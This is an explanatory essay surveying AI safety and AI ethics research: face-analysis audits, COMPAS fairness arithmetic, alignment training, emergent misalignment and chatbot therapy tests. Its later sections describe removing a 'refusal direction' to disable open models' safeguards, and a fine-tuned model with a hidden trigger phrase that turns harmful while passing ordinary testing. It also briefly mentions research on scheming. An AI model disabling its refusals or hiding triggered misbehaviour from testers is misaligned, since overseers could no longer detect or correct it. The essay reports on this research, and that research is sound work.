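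By 2020, many researchers expected advanced AI to come from large neural networks, the kind of model behind today's chatbots. They began to spend less time on idealised agents and more on experiments with real models. Some worked on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. In 2021, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah were among the former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic. Paul Christiano, another author of "Concrete Problems", also left OpenAI and started the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, opened that year and later became known for "AI control", the design of safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them.

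Research on advanced AI was still a small field in 2021. *AI Development for the Public Interest*, published that year, describes a "nascent research community" that had no conference of its own, although its workshops had become regular events at the big machine learning conferences. AI ethics already had two dedicated conferences, which had existed for three years.

### How the community recruits and decides what it knows

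In 2022, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began to study this community from outside. Their paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), describes it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The values came largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Many of its members gave great weight to people who might live centuries from now, which made preventing human extinction look exceptionally valuable.

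Ahmed told the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that the team began with the grants of the FTX Future Fund. This charity was connected to the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried and dissolved when his company went bankrupt in November 2022. The team looked at who did AI safety work, what they read and where they discussed it, and Ahmed interviewed people in the field. A talk announcement from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, also mentions a companion project on the daily work of alignment researchers.

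This kind of study can show how a community works, but it can't measure how many members hold a given belief. Starting with the grants of a fund committed to effective altruism probably also made the movement look more central than a sample of, say, university computer scientists would have. Ahmed previously held a position at the AI Now Institute and is openly critical of the field, although she describes most of her interviewees as "very earnest".

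The paper identifies four mechanisms that hold the community together: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

Career advice is one way people come to work on AI safety. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides to work on risks from AI and takes a job at a company that builds language models. A real student might have used 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation from the effective altruism movement, which ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. AI safety scored well on neglect because so few people worked on it. The organisation's job board lists posts at AI companies among the ways to reduce existential risk. Ahmed objects that the field is still described as neglected even though it now has so much money.

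A student of the field would also read its forums, where members decide whose arguments deserve attention. *From Paperclips to Bombs: The Evolution of AI Risk Discourse* reports that LessWrong's moderators review every newcomer's first contributions and that votes from established users count for more. The Alignment Forum is stricter. Transformer reports that a new member needs "significant trust" from existing ones, and that working on alignment for a living isn't sufficient. These rules surely keep out a lot of bad posts, but they also make it difficult for an outsider with a good objection to be heard, since the objection is often aimed at the people who decide whether to let it through.

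Forecasting gives people worried about advanced AI a date they can act on, for instance when choosing a career. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when somebody could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy, partly by comparing the computing power this would take with estimates for the human brain. Cotra's median was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. The report circulated as a draft on the forums, so most of the scrutiny came from readers there. A forecast with a date can also be fairly tested, and Ahmed wonders what people who expect either disaster or utopia within three to five years will say when the time is up.

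Research papers gave newcomers problems to work on. "Concrete Problems" listed five and proposed experiments for each, so a student could join the field by making progress on one. The DeepMind team that built the simulated worlds adopted several of the paper's categories. Much other work appeared only on forums, where people built on it without waiting for peer review. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons that researchers outside universities gave for avoiding the usual venues: they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or they were too busy.

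Formal papers don't necessarily get much outside checking either. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their own limitations seriously. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with a sample this small, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%.

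Prize competitions are open to people with no job or degree in the field. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered money for ways to make an AI system report what it believes rather than what a person would like to hear. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but nobody won the $50,000 and $100,000 prizes for a solution. The organisers chose the question and judged the answers, so an entrant who thought the question made no sense, perhaps because a language model doesn't have beliefs, would have had little to submit.

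### Did a close network make people think alike?

Ahmed and colleagues think it matters how this community reaches its conclusions, because its members advise governments and work throughout the technology industry. Other critics complain that people who share funders, friends and assumptions will miss the same mistakes. Silva and Oduro call the community "dynamic, yet insular". Bo and colleagues summarise earlier critics who thought that its ties to effective altruism and the rationalists had made it ideologically uniform and excluded outsiders.

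Transformer describes how funding and social ties could lead much of the field to make the same mistake. Much of the money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism. Many researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where their friends, partners and housemates often work in the same field. If a few donors overrate one research programme, a large share of the field may follow them, and the people best placed to object may depend on those donors for their next grant. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so this criticism comes from inside the network it describes.

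In 2025, a group of researchers compared the study of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with research on language in apes about fifty years earlier, when scientists who hoped to find language read too much into the animals' behaviour. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers reporting scheming. The researchers wanted better evidence because they took the risk seriously.

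Some people in the field make a similar complaint. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) lists "not enough independent thought" among the mistakes its interviewees raised. The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion but couldn't get anyone from MIRI, the field's oldest organisation, so the answers probably leave out the field's most pessimistic views.

Defenders reply that the field built its own institutions because universities had little interest in the subject. Krueger told Transformer that most academics considered it "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what you feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Public funding agencies also showed little interest in alignment research. In 2008, someone who wanted to work full-time on superintelligent machines had few options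 besides MIRI and FHI. Small fields also tend to be close-knit, and academics often have friends and partners who do the same work.

This explains well why the institutions exist, but less well why researchers kept relying on them once they had academic alternatives. Berkeley had a centre from 2016, and safety workshops were a regular part of the main machine learning conferences by 2021. Krueger's list of excuses suggests that some people stayed away from academic venues because the forums were quicker and their friends were already there. They had some justification, since peer review in computer science is slow and often poor, and someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years has reason to hurry. But a researcher in a hurry can also be wrong, and outside review is one of the easier ways to find out.

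The network has tolerated some quite basic disagreement. In 2020, 80,000 Hours, the movement's own careers service, released a long interview with Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, who explained why he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. The book was the field's most famous, and its author was Garfinkel's colleague. Garfinkel still considered AI safety and governance high priorities. A defender could take this as a sign that the case for the field never depended on one argument, while a critic might ask what would have changed his mind about those priorities too.

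## What kinds of work do the two communities do?

The two communities ask different questions, but some of their work looks much the same. People in both give a company's product carefully chosen inputs and count how often it goes wrong.

### Testing a product from outside

An audit measures a system's outputs or effects across groups or settings, and outsiders can often do one without the company's help. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman, to see how its accuracy varied with sex and skin colour together. Existing collections of test photographs could hardly show this. In IJB-A, a collection that a US government agency released, only 4.4% of the people were women with darker skin, so a product could get every one of them wrong and still be more than 95% accurate.

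Buolamwini and Gebru therefore made their own collection from the public official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Most of the six parliaments had an unusually high share of women. Racial categories differ between countries and each includes many skin tones, so they used a six-point scale of skin types from dermatology, and a dermatologist made the final decision on each face. They called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker". In spring 2017, they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the share of each group that each product misclassified.

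| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall accuracy was between 88% and 94%, so a customer who saw only that figure would have had no idea.

Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately to check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments could explain the errors. South Africa's photographs were about as sharp as the European ones, and its parliament had both lighter and darker members. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or lighter women, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker women. The comparison is a little weak because the South African group had only about 27 lighter women, but the other two products also did worst on darker women. Buolamwini and Gebru didn't conclude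 that skin colour alone caused the errors, because darker skin might go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training photographs.

They sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, before naming them publicly, and all three released new versions of their software within seven months of the audit's publication. A repeat of the audit in August 2018 used the same portraits, which the companies had never received. The gap in error rates between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women was 17% in the repeat audit. IBM's own test had found a rate of about 3.5% because it counted only the answers the software gave with very high confidence.

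The repeat audit also covered Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Their products misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Public embarrassment probably explains why the companies in the first audit did better, although nobody had tested earlier versions of Amazon's and Kairos's products, so those may have been improving too.

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) checked whether the improvement extended to tasks that nobody had audited. It used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. In classifying gender, the gap between the best and worst groups was at most half a percentage point for Microsoft and Amazon, which had both been publicly audited by then. It was 19 points for Clarifai, which hadn't. But in guessing age to within eight years, the gap for Microsoft and Amazon was about 29 points, and darker-skinned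 women again came last. The sample is small, but the result suggests that companies mainly fix what somebody has publicly tested.

Raji and colleagues, including the two researchers who conducted the original audit, also doubted that better gender classification was worthwhile. Software that sorts everyone into two sexes can harm transgender and non-binary people even when its makers would call the answer correct. Closing the accuracy gap may also require more photographs of under-represented people, and IBM had built a "diverse" data set from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

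An audit that only tests whether a product works equally well for everyone can't settle whether anyone should sell it. In June 2022, Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it would stop offering software that infers gender, age or emotion, except in some tools for disabled people. Its reasons included the risk of stereotyping and unfair denial of services, but the statement doesn't mention the earlier audit.

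### Why a risk score can't be fair in every way

Researchers also need to decide what a fair result would be. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, reporters obtained the scores of thousands of people in Broward County, Florida, where officials mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters matched the scores with arrest records for the following two years. They treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

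Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had received a higher-risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, 48% had a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk score meant much the same for both groups. The figures roughly support this, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with such a score had a new arrest.

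Both sides had described the same data correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that their two standards of fairness conflict whenever one group reoffends more often than the other. The argument needs four quantities:

- The base rate is the share of a group that reoffends.
- Precision is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- The miss rate is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk.
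- The false-alarm rate is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk.

Suppose a tool predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 100 people, where the base rates of reoffending are 50% and 40%, and it has a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 40% in both. In the first group, 50 people reoffend and the tool catches 30 of them. Those 30 must be 60% of everyone it labels high risk, so it labels 50 people high risk, including 20 who don't reoffend. Its false alarm rate is therefore 20 out of 50 non-reoffenders, or 40%.

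In the second group, 40 people reoffend and the tool catches 24. By the same reasoning, it labels 40 people high risk, and 16 of them are false alarms. But this group has 60 non-reoffenders, so the false-alarm rate is only about 27%. The tool performs equally well for both groups on two measures, but it wrongly labels non-reoffenders high risk far more often in the first group.

The general version follows the same steps. If a group has N people and a base rate of p, the tool catches N × p × (1 − miss rate) reoffenders. For each person it catches, precision fixes the number of false alarms at (1 − precision) / precision. Dividing the total number of false alarms by the N × (1 − p) people who don't reoffend gives Chouldechova's equation:

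false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

If precision and the miss rate are the same for both groups, only the first fraction can differ, and it rises with the base rate. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the tool never raises a false alarm. Neither was true in Broward County, where the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

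A designer can choose which measure will differ between the groups. To raise the second group's false-alarm rate to 40% at the same precision, the tool would have to label 60 of that group's members high risk, including 36 of its 40 reoffenders, which would cut the group's miss rate to 10%. The tool could instead have the same miss rate and false-alarm rate in both groups, but its precision in the second group would then fall to 50%, and a judge would have to know a defendant's group to interpret a "high risk" label.

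Which of these is worst depends on how the court uses the score. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives high-risk defendants a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference between the groups is the extra time multiplied by the difference in false-alarm rates. With the Broward County figures, an extra year for high-risk defendants would add about 11 weeks more, on average, to the sentences of Black non-reoffenders than to those of white ones. If a high-risk label instead brought help, such as closer support after release, Black non-reoffenders would get more of it because of the same imbalance.

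*The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) reports that COMPAS labelled Black people high risk too often for their actual rate of reoffending, and white people too rarely. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's reporters had kept too many reoffenders in their data, which raised the overall base rate from about 36% to 45%. The error distorts precision and any comparison with the base rate, but it barely affects the false-alarm and miss rates, so the reporters' main finding still holds.

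All these figures also count arrests instead of crimes, so some of the difference in base rates may come from how closely the police watch Black neighbourhoods. The equation is arithmetic and would hold either way, but a court can't use it to check whether the numbers in it are the right ones.

### Documents, lists of harms and affected people

Audits usually happen after a company has released its product, but other researchers have tried to get developers to record potential problems earlier. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, documents that would accompany a data set and explain who collected it, whom it covers, whether those people consented and which uses to avoid. IBM would have had to address the lack of consent in a datasheet for its collection of faces.

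Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed in 2019 with model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and report its performance for different groups. One of their sample cards, for smile-detection software, broke down the errors by age and sex. It showed that the software was especially likely to detect smiles on older men who weren't smiling. Someone choosing software for a camera could learn this from the card without running a test.

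Raji and colleagues thought such documents could encourage designers to think harder about their process if auditors required them. Without an auditor, the developer chooses which groups to report on. Large AI companies have since adopted the format for new models. They often call the document a "system card" and devote much of it to tests for dangerous abilities.

Harm taxonomies, which are organised lists of possible harms, help researchers write good model cards and plan audits by giving them some idea of what could go wrong. Laura Weidinger and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, published one for language models in 2022. It covers 21 risks in six areas, from hate speech and leaked private information to environmental harm, and separates the risks that people had already observed from those they only expected.

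Renee Shelby and colleagues published a broader taxonomy of five kinds of harm in 2023, based on a review of 172 research papers. Face software can cause all five. A product that misclassifies darker-skinned women more often gives them worse service. Sorting people by sex can reinforce stereotypes, which is a harm of representation. Some transgender Uber drivers lost access to work when face software locked them out of their accounts, a harm of allocation. A stalker could use face recognition to identify a stranger, an interpersonal harm, and governments could use it for mass surveillance, a harm to society. The taxonomy helps an auditor notice that error rates capture only some of these harms, but it doesn't show how common each one is or which to prevent first.

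Some researchers go further and give affected people a share in the design, which is called participatory research. In a study published in 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food and needed software to decide which organisation should get each donation. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each compared pairs of possible deliveries, weighing things like the length of the drive against the poverty of the area. The researchers built a model of each person's choices, and for every new donation, each model's choice counted as a vote. The method distributed food more fairly than the charity had before, and participants came to see the process as fairer too.

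A small charity with no product to sell is an easy case for participatory work. A company can invite a few people to a workshop and then build what it had already planned, which critics call "participation washing".

### Training, reading and testing a model

AI safety researchers often change models as well as measure them. The standard example of alignment training for a language model is InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. OpenAI then adapted the method it had tried on software agents in 2017. The contractors ranked several answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. It then used reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce answers that the second one scored highly.

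People preferred the retrained models' answers to those of GPT-3, the model OpenAI had started from, even when the retrained model was more than a hundred times smaller. The retrained models also made fewer things up. They produced slightly less toxic language but showed no real improvement on tests for social bias, so a method from the AI safety community did little for a central concern of the other community. The method also teaches a model to give answers its raters approve of, which can be wrong.

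Interpretability researchers look inside the model instead. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied chatbots' refusals of harmful requests. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of possible activations.

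"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" examined 13 openly available chat models and found in each a direction in the activations that affects whether the model refuses a request. Removing this direction mostly stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. A behaviour that companies had put a lot of training into therefore depended on something surprisingly simple. The experiment doesn't explain how a model recognises a harmful request in the first place, and the method gives anyone with a copy of an open model an easy way to disable its safeguards.

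Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone do serious damage. In an early study from 2024, OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written tasks about creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use only the internet, while the others could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, but comparing 25 people with 25 others could easily miss a real effect. The study also tested knowledge only on paper, and someone with a correct plan can still fail in the laboratory.

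Safety researchers call this kind of trial an uplift study because it measures how much a model adds to what people could do without it. The result for GPT-4 is weak evidence about newer models, including those that companies added safeguards to in 2025.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Alignment training can also go wrong in ways nobody intended, as Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They used 6,000 examples, all about programming, in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains an undisclosed security hole.

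The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person might try. On eight such questions, it gave a harmful or hostile answer about 20% of the time. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others suggested dangerous activities to the bored user. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

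They trained several other models for comparison, because the result had some fairly boring possible explanations.

| What the model learned from | Answers to unrelated questions |
| --- | --- |
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | Harmful about 20% of the time |
| Secure code | Practically never harmful |
| Insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a security class | Practically never harmful |
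| Replies that comply with harmful requests | Seldom harmful |

The model trained on secure code shows that learning to program wasn't the problem. The security-class version is more informative because its replies contained the same insecure code. Only the user's request differed, which made the reply helpful instead of treacherous. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such a reply.

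The last model in the table was jailbroken, meaning it had lost its safeguards against harmful requests. Emergent misalignment differs from jailbreaking because, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains, a misaligned model may still refuse a direct request for something harmful while giving worse answers to open-ended questions.

In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. It then gave harmful answers to other questions when the phrase was present and behaved normally otherwise. A company that tested this model without knowing the phrase would probably have found nothing wrong.

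The 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, and the rate was lower on a wider set. Another AI model graded the answers. But the comparison models answered the same questions and had the same grader, so a bad choice of questions wouldn't explain why one model did so much worse than the others.

Later experiments made the effect simpler and easier to study. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* describes experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips had the same result as training on insecure code, across three families of open models. In some cases the researchers changed the model only through a small added component that works along a single direction, much like the one for refusals. OpenAI researchers found an internal feature that was active when a model processed the words of morally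 dubious characters, and that became more active in misaligned models. Strengthening this feature made an aligned model produce misaligned responses. The researchers could also reverse most of the misalignment by training on a few hundred good examples.

These results suggest that it is easier to train a model to be generally bad than to teach it one bad habit. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested this by varying the training schedule, hoping to find one that taught the narrow task equally well without changing the model's other behaviour. They found no strong example. That doesn't prove a narrow solution is impossible, and other researchers have looked for one by penalising the model whenever its answers outside the task drift from the original model's.

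Zhang and colleagues also tried to explain why the fine-tuned model answered some questions much worse than others. The original model's activations on a question helped predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it, so part of the pattern existed before fine-tuning. This may help developers decide what to check before they fine-tune a model. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations in similar ways for the training examples and the unrelated questions.

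### Who studies people?

No user received these harmful answers, so the experiment can't show how they would have affected people. Bo and colleagues asked 93 researchers about work that collects data directly from people, such as through interviews, trials or workplace observation, and then interviewed 17 of the researchers. They excluded studies of existing data sets, so Gender Shades wouldn't have qualified.

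Every group wanted to do more of this than it did. Sociotechnical researchers did more of it than technical or governance researchers, and also wanted to do the most. For the studies they would like to do, people preferred real settings to laboratories.

To compare attitudes, Bo and colleagues asked how useful various methods would be for each of four problems: programmers losing their skills, small languages dying out, biased decisions in places like courts, and human extinction. For a serious problem that already exists, such as biased decisions, sociotechnical researchers rated studies of people about 0.74 points higher than other methods on a five-point scale. This preference was weaker for problems that were less serious or further off.

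Technical researchers' preference for studies of people was about 0.32 points smaller across the harms. By these estimates, they still favoured such studies for biased decisions, were close to neutral for extinction and leaned slightly against them for dying languages. The difference is one of degree, and it also depends on the options in the questionnaire. For extinction, one option was to interview teams whose deployed systems had behaved in worrying ways, but such interviews can reveal only a limited amount about a system that hasn't been built.

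Some of the reasons researchers gave for avoiding human studies were good. A governance researcher thought existing trials of people working with AI were badly designed and poorly controlled. Companies also update their models so often that a trial may describe a product nobody uses any more. Other reasons were more about habit and status. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence, such as interviews, might be "easier to manipulate". A woman who works on theory avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. Technical researchers collaborated least with other disciplines. When they wanted human evidence, several preferred uplift studies, which give a numerical result.

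The survey also asked what had actually got in the way, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Barrier | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Doubts about usefulness or robustness | 1.2 |
| Worries about career | 0.9 |

Practical problems are a much bigger obstacle to studies of people than doubts about the method, so a researcher can value such studies highly and still never do one. One interviewee had planned a study of people working with AI that would have cost $300,000, but had to drop it after losing a grant. Another put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000. The second interviewee also had a colleague who was running a large study of people and wanted to go back to benchmarks, which can produce a good result in a few months.

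Career worries received low ratings on average but mattered a great deal to some students, who depend on a supervisor's approval. One said their adviser only wanted to improve benchmark scores and build human-level AI. The student planned to "shoehorn in" the questions they cared about while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

The survey probably overstates how receptive the field is to human studies. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the IASEAI conference, and the people who agreed to an interview were likely to be interested in human studies already. Only seven of the 93 participants worked in industry, although companies produce some of the most influential research. The team members all do human studies, but they warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to make a weak study look well grounded.

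Nonprofits and companies often have no ethics board to approve research on people, which matters most when the research topic is dangerous. One interviewee, a policy manager at a nonprofit, pays for student fellowships at universities so that the studies can go through ethics review there.

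## How did generative AI change research on deployed systems?

AI ethics researchers were writing about language models before most people had used one. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether such models could be too big. They presented the paper at FAccT twenty months before ChatGPT came out. Google had already dismissed Gebru in a dispute over a draft of it.

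### Which of the warnings came true?

Bender and colleagues' first objection to ever larger models was that they harmed the environment. They cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Researchers at Google later argued that this figure was far too high. Bender and colleagues also argued that people in the Maldives, which is threatened by rising seas, would suffer some of the damage even though nobody was building these models for their language, Dhivehi.

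Their second objection was that training text taken from the web can be huge but still narrow, because some people write much more of the web than others. OpenAI chose the text for GPT-2, an early model, by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men. Cleaning the data can narrow it further. One large data set excluded every page that contained any of about 400 words, mostly related to sex, which probably removed many pages by and for LGBTQ people along with the pornography.

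The third objection gave the paper its title. A "stochastic parrot" joins pieces of language according to how likely they are to go together, without reference to meaning. People can't help reading intention into fluent text, so they will treat it as the words of someone accountable for it. Bender and colleagues expected people to use such models to write term papers and extremist propaganda. They also warned that models could repeat stereotypes and reveal personal information from their training data.

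Much of what the paper predicted has happened. Students hand in essays written by chatbots, and researchers have documented language models giving stereotyped answers and leaking private data. It is harder to tell how much language models have contributed to extremist recruitment. The paper was about text, so its predictions didn't include fake sexual images.

The claims in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" about the limits of language models have not held up well. Bender and colleagues wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when a model does well on a test of understanding, and suggested that work on such tests might be leading researchers "down the garden path". Language models have since written working software and proved new mathematical theorems, which is hard to explain if they are only "haphazardly stitching together" familiar phrases. Bender and colleagues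 also doubted that even large companies could retrain their models often enough to keep up with changes in language, but companies now replace their models often.

There are two ways to defend the description of language models as "stochastic parrots". One is that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defined a language model as a system trained to predict text, while today's chatbots get much further training, such as on people's rankings of their answers. The other is that a system without intentions doesn't understand anything, however well it performs. This may be right, but it makes the claim about the meaning of "understand", so the claim can no longer be used to predict which tasks a model will fail.

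Most of the harms the paper named can also come from capable models. A capable chatbot can still repeat stereotypes, and people have more reason to rely on it than on a weaker one.

### Measuring bias without a right answer

Generative AI also took away the field's usual way of measuring unfairness. A court's risk score makes a prediction that later turns out right or wrong, so a researcher can compare error rates between groups. Now suppose somebody asks a chatbot for help with a job application. Thousands of different answers would be acceptable, and the chatbot might give another one tomorrow. The researcher usually doesn't know the user's race or whether they got the job. There is no false-alarm rate to calculate, because nobody has defined a false alarm. (If an employer uses the same chatbot to accept or reject applicants, it becomes a predictive system again and the old measures work.)

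Researchers have tried several replacements. One is to send pairs of requests that differ only in a name or a dialect, which is close to what Sweeney did with Google's ads in 2013. They can then see whether the answers differ, but they still have to decide which differences are harmful. If a chatbot suggests halal restaurants to a user with an Arabic name, some people would call it thoughtful and others stereotyping.

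Another method is to collect thousands of answers and have software score them for toxicity. Bender and colleagues pointed out that the scoring software can be biased, since one widely used product gave higher toxicity scores to sentences that merely mentioned marginalised groups. Suppose a scorer wrongly flags 10% of harmless sentences about gay people and 2% of other harmless sentences. A chatbot that wrote only harmless sentences would look five times as toxic when it wrote about gay people as when it wrote about anything else. Its developer could improve the score by training it to avoid mentioning gay people.

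Researchers also give models questionnaires designed for people. A model's answers may depend on the wording or on whether the questions are multiple choice, and they may not match its behavior in conversation. "Randomness, Not Representation", a 2025 FAccT paper by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, examines tests of models' cultural values.

All these methods require someone to decide in advance which groups and harms to look for. Bender and colleagues noted that most audits of language models started from American categories of race and gender, which may miss the divisions that matter elsewhere. Definitions of harm also differ within a country. Men and women judge online sexual harassment differently, so any score for "inappropriate" text favors some people's judgments over others'.

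Researchers studying a chatbot may disagree about whether a response contains an error. Those who disagreed about COMPAS could at least calculate the same error rates from the same data, although those older measures weren't neutral either.

### What researchers study now

*Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (Hagendorff, 2024) reviewed 179 documents and found 378 ethical issues, which it grouped into 19 topics. Fairness was still the most discussed by far. Compared with earlier reviews of ethics guidelines, new subjects included copyright, jailbreaking and hallucination (a model presenting something false as fact), while accountability and trustworthiness had become less important. Some of that change may come from the kind of document reviewed, because company and government guidelines use words like "accountability" more than research papers do.

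ACM FAccT's *List of accepted papers* for 2025 includes examples of the new work. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell wrote about how easily anyone can get software to make sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people, without the person's consent. The field began by looking for harmful errors, such as those made by face analysis systems, but a deepfake generator does the most damage when it works perfectly. The person harmed is also usually not the user, so a survey of users would not reveal the harm.

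Copyright raises another problem of consent. Developers train generative models on enormous amounts of writing and art, mostly without asking the people who made it. Datasheets already had a place to record consent, but the new legal question is whether a developer needed permission to copy people's work. Wei and colleagues asked how copyright law should treat the choices a developer makes when designing a language model.

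Data workers label, write or check the material that models learn from. This work can be traumatic, as it was for OpenAI's contractors in Kenya, because someone has to read violent or abusive text before a model can learn to avoid it. Pendse and colleagues studied how to protect the mental health of people who test AI systems, which can require them to provoke the worst answers they can.

Researchers now study the energy AI systems use after training as well as during it. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can easily consume more energy answering questions than it took to train. Luccioni and Crawford examined the Jevons paradox with Strubell, who had led the study behind the 284-tonne estimate. In this paradox, a more efficient technology becomes cheaper, people use more of it, and total consumption may rise.

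Other researchers study the advice chatbots give. Gourabathina and colleagues tested how information with no medical relevance affects language models' clinical decisions. Advice about voting is a simpler case, since a chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting. Some subjects came from AI safety. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analysed 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES and found that they now include work on preventing jailbreaking.

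### Can a chatbot be a therapist?

Many people already use chatbots for mental health support. In one survey of American adults with a diagnosed mental health condition who used language models, almost half had used them for this purpose. More than half of those found it helpful, and 9% had received dismissive, incorrect or offensive replies.

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could do a therapist's job. They drew up a list of 17 features of good care from ten American and British professional guidelines and therapy manuals, then tested the models on a few of these features, such as not stigmatising clients and not going along with delusions. In both experiments, they gave the models a summary of the guidelines beforehand to help them do as well as possible.

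The first experiment used an existing survey of American attitudes to mental illness. Moore and colleagues gave five models 72 short descriptions of a fictional person with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only everyday troubles, and asked questions such as whether they would work closely with this person. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 did so 75% of the time. No model gave a stigmatising answer about the person with everyday troubles. All five always answered that they would be unwilling to have someone with alcohol dependence marry into the family. It is a little unclear what this answer measures, because a language model has no family, and Moore and colleagues accept that survey answers may not predict how a model would treat a client.

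The second experiment was more direct. A psychiatrist on the team helped write ten messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessions and compulsions. Each message came with a yes-or-no question for judging the reply. In one message, a user who has just lost their job asks about tall bridges in New York, and a reply that lists some is inappropriate. These questions solve the measurement problem because they allow free text to be marked right or wrong again. GPT-4o marked the replies, and a clinician and a computer scientist checked its marking on 100 of them, with nearly perfect agreement.

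| Who replied | Appropriate replies |
| --- | --- |
| 16 human therapists | 93% |
| GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models | Under 80% |
| Five commercial therapy chatbots | About 50% |

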